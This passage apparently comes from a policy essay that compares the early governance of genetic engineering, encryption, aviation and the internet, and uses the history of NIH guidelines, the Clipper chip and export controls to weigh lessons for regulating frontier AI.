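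Congress considered regulating all genetic engineering research, whoever funded it. Bills in 1977 and 1978 ranged from a total moratorium to licences for laboratories, and two of them got through committee, but none reached the floor of either chamber. A milder bill in 1980 would have required companies and other privately funded laboratories to report their work to the government, but it also failed. Some states and cities passed their own rules.

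This gives the ownership argument some support, because the government had binding rules for the scientists it funded within about three years but still had no equivalent law for private companies in 1982. However, Congress may have lost interest because the danger seemed to be shrinking, regardless of who owned the laboratories. By 1978 NIH had found its original guidelines too strict, and in 1981 it exempted work with a common laboratory strain of bacteria used in about 80 percent of experiments. Johnson notes that many people had come to think the early fears were exaggerated.

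Grants would give the government much less power over frontier AI, because developers raise most of their money from investors and customers. The nearest equivalent to a grant is a government contract, and Anthropic gave up its defense business rather than accept the Pentagon's terms.

### How the government lost control of encryption

Until the 1970s, the US government had a near monopoly on advanced encryption because few others had a use for it. In 1976, the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method called public key cryptography, in which each person has two linked keys. Anyone can use the published key to scramble a message, but only the private key can unscramble it. This allowed strangers to communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a secret.

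The National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded academic work on the method. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the NSF to stop funding such research. The NSA could not control cryptography through federal grants, as NIH had controlled genetic engineering, because the NSF awarded them.

The NSA then turned to export law, warning the organisers of a cryptography conference that their meeting would violate the rules on exporting weapons. The warning led to bad press and hearings in Congress. In 1979 the NSA tried talking to researchers openly, and they accepted a limited national security review of their work. The review worked for a while, but companies soon wanted encryption for banking and other business, and Vermeer writes that the government did too little to involve them in its decisions.

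The Clinton administration proposed a compromise in April 1993. As Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, explain, the Clipper chip would give telephone users strong encryption while letting the police listen in:

1. A manufacturer would put the chip in a telephone, where it scrambled calls with a method the NSA kept secret.
2. Each chip had its own key. The government kept a copy in two halves, one at the Commerce Department and one at the Treasury.
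3. During a call, the chip also sent a block of data that officials could use to find the right key.
4. Police with legal authorisation could get both halves of the key and unscramble the call.

Nobody had to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many that it would become the standard. Of the 320 comments the government received on the plan, two were favorable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the third step and keep the encryption, so criminals could use the chip to keep the government from reading their communications.

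The administration kept trying to get access to keys, using export rules as leverage. These rules generally limited exported products to 40-bit keys, which the NSA could break. No law restricted encryption inside the United States, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and foreign versions. Export limits could therefore weaken the encryption Americans bought. In October 1996 the administration offered to allow 56-bit exports for two years if companies developed products that gave the authorities a way to recover keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key.

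By then strong encryption was already spreading abroad. Pretty Good Privacy, a free program released in 1991, had left the country over the internet, and in 1993 a software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products. The State Department also applied the export rules inconsistently, letting an engineer export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that such code was speech protected by the First Amendment, although another court had dismissed a similar challenge.

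For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people from government, industry and advocacy groups about what ended the policy. Most gave a leading role to companies' warnings that foreign customers would refuse to buy products the US government could unlock. Those warnings became harder to rebut in 1997, when the European Commission rejected the American approach and an organisation of 29 mostly wealthy countries declined to support it.

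Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow to the Clipper chip. The two accounts are compatible, because the flaw ended the chip in 1994 but the plan to hold keys survived for about three more years. The interviews are limited evidence because former officials may protect their reputations or be unable to discuss secrets. One former NSA official disagreed with the rest and thought the court rulings mattered most. The White House removed almost all limits on exporting retail encryption in September 1999.

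Private ownership helped to defeat this policy. Stewart Baker, once the NSA's top lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody looked too closely at the companies' claim about lost sales, which suggests that a claim of harm to a growing industry could stop a policy even with little proof. But the government would have struggled anyway, because anyone with a computer could copy the code and Congress had not given the NSA power over mathematics similar to the Atomic Energy Act, which could make even a physicist's private calculation secret.

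### RAND's comparison

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and drew three main conclusions:

- **Consensus:** Rules last when the people who make and use a technology agree on its risks and on how to behave. Researchers accepted the pause on recombinant DNA, whereas encryption policy collapsed as companies and the government came to want different things.
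- **Physical assets:** Governments can track uranium or inspect a laboratory much more easily than they can stop people from copying software or knowledge.
- **Public-private partnership:** Governments need the cooperation of companies and researchers, and do better when they plan for it from the start.

The internet fits the ownership argument least well of the four cases, because it shows that a state can fund a technology from the beginning and still choose not to govern it, especially when nobody thinks it is dangerous. The Defense Department funded the internet's early development, and the NSF managed its main American network until the network was privatised in 1995. The government could have kept much more control but deliberately gave it to private organisations. One of them, which writes the internet's technical standards, later refused a US request for changes that would have made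 lawful surveillance easier.

Vermeer's conclusions about consensus are plausible but hard to test. Agreement is easy to find in hindsight when rules have succeeded, and Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people already cited them as models for AI. Individuals can also defy a consensus. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose DNA he had edited as embryos, despite his country's regulations and warnings from other scientists, and he went to prison for three years.

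Vermeer matches possible futures for AI to different governance precedents. If dangerous AI needs expensive hardware that governments can monitor, something like nuclear controls might work. If AI turns out to pose little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is both dangerous and cheap to build, Vermeer recommends building agreement among researchers and companies, as in genetic engineering, and warns against repeating the fight over encryption.

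That analysis describes AI as it stood in 2024. Vermeer wrote that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked detail and that a pause was unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, though an alarming incident might change this. AI agents have since caused several alarming incidents, but Congress still hasn't passed a law.

### Which explanations survive

| | Aviation | Genetic engineering | Encryption |
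|---|---|---|---|
| Who developed it | inventors and companies, with military and airmail orders | mostly university scientists | the government, then academics and companies |
| First institution | Aeronautics Branch, 1926 | NIH advisory committee, 1974 | research review agreed with academics after 1979 |
| First binding federal rule | licences, December 1926 | guidelines for grant holders, June 1976 | weapons export rules, applied by 1979 |
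| Time from invention to rule | 23 years | about 3 years | under 3 years, counting from 1976 |
| What moved the government | industry demand and a naval crash | scientists' warnings | fear of losing intelligence |

The government-owned bomb falls in the middle, at about seven and a half years from the discovery of fission to the Atomic Energy Act. Aviation's interval looks long partly because few people flew commercially before the 1920s. The rules being compared also differ greatly, since aircraft licences covered private companies and the NIH guidelines did not. But the intervals give no sign that private development always delays the first binding rule.

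Whether a rule works depends more on physical chokepoints than on how early the rule arrives. The government applied export rules to encryption very early, but they failed because code was easy to copy. Aircraft were easier to control because an inspector could find one and ground it. Frontier AI resembles both cases. Governments can find the huge data centers used to train a model, but they cannot recall copies of the model once its developer has released it openly.

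Agreement on the danger is a good explanation for why the genetic engineering guidelines came quickly. It does not explain why Congress failed to pass a law in 1977, although disagreement about the size of the danger may have contributed. Agreement can also be slow to produce results. The aviation industry and Hoover wanted safety rules for years before they got them.

A visible accident can speed up the creation of rules and institutions, but it isn't necessary. The scientists at Asilomar acted before any disaster had happened. The effect of an accident seems to depend on whether it threatens someone who has the power to act. Dozens of crashes in 1922 did not persuade Congress to regulate private flying, but one naval crash in 1925 became a political problem for the president and helped produce a law within nine months. Three Mile Island likewise pushed power companies to set up their own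 inspectorate, INPO, within the year.

Industry demand for rules best explains the regulation of aviation, and industry opposition fits the end of encryption controls. Demand explains less about AI, because several leading developers asked for federal rules in 2026 and did not get them. Aviation companies had also waited years for Congress, but they needed a law more urgently because without one they struggled to get insurance and attract passengers. AI companies have already found customers and investors without a federal licence, so they can ask for regulation and keep growing if Congress refuses. That might change if more insurers exclude AI from their policies and customers start to insist on cover.
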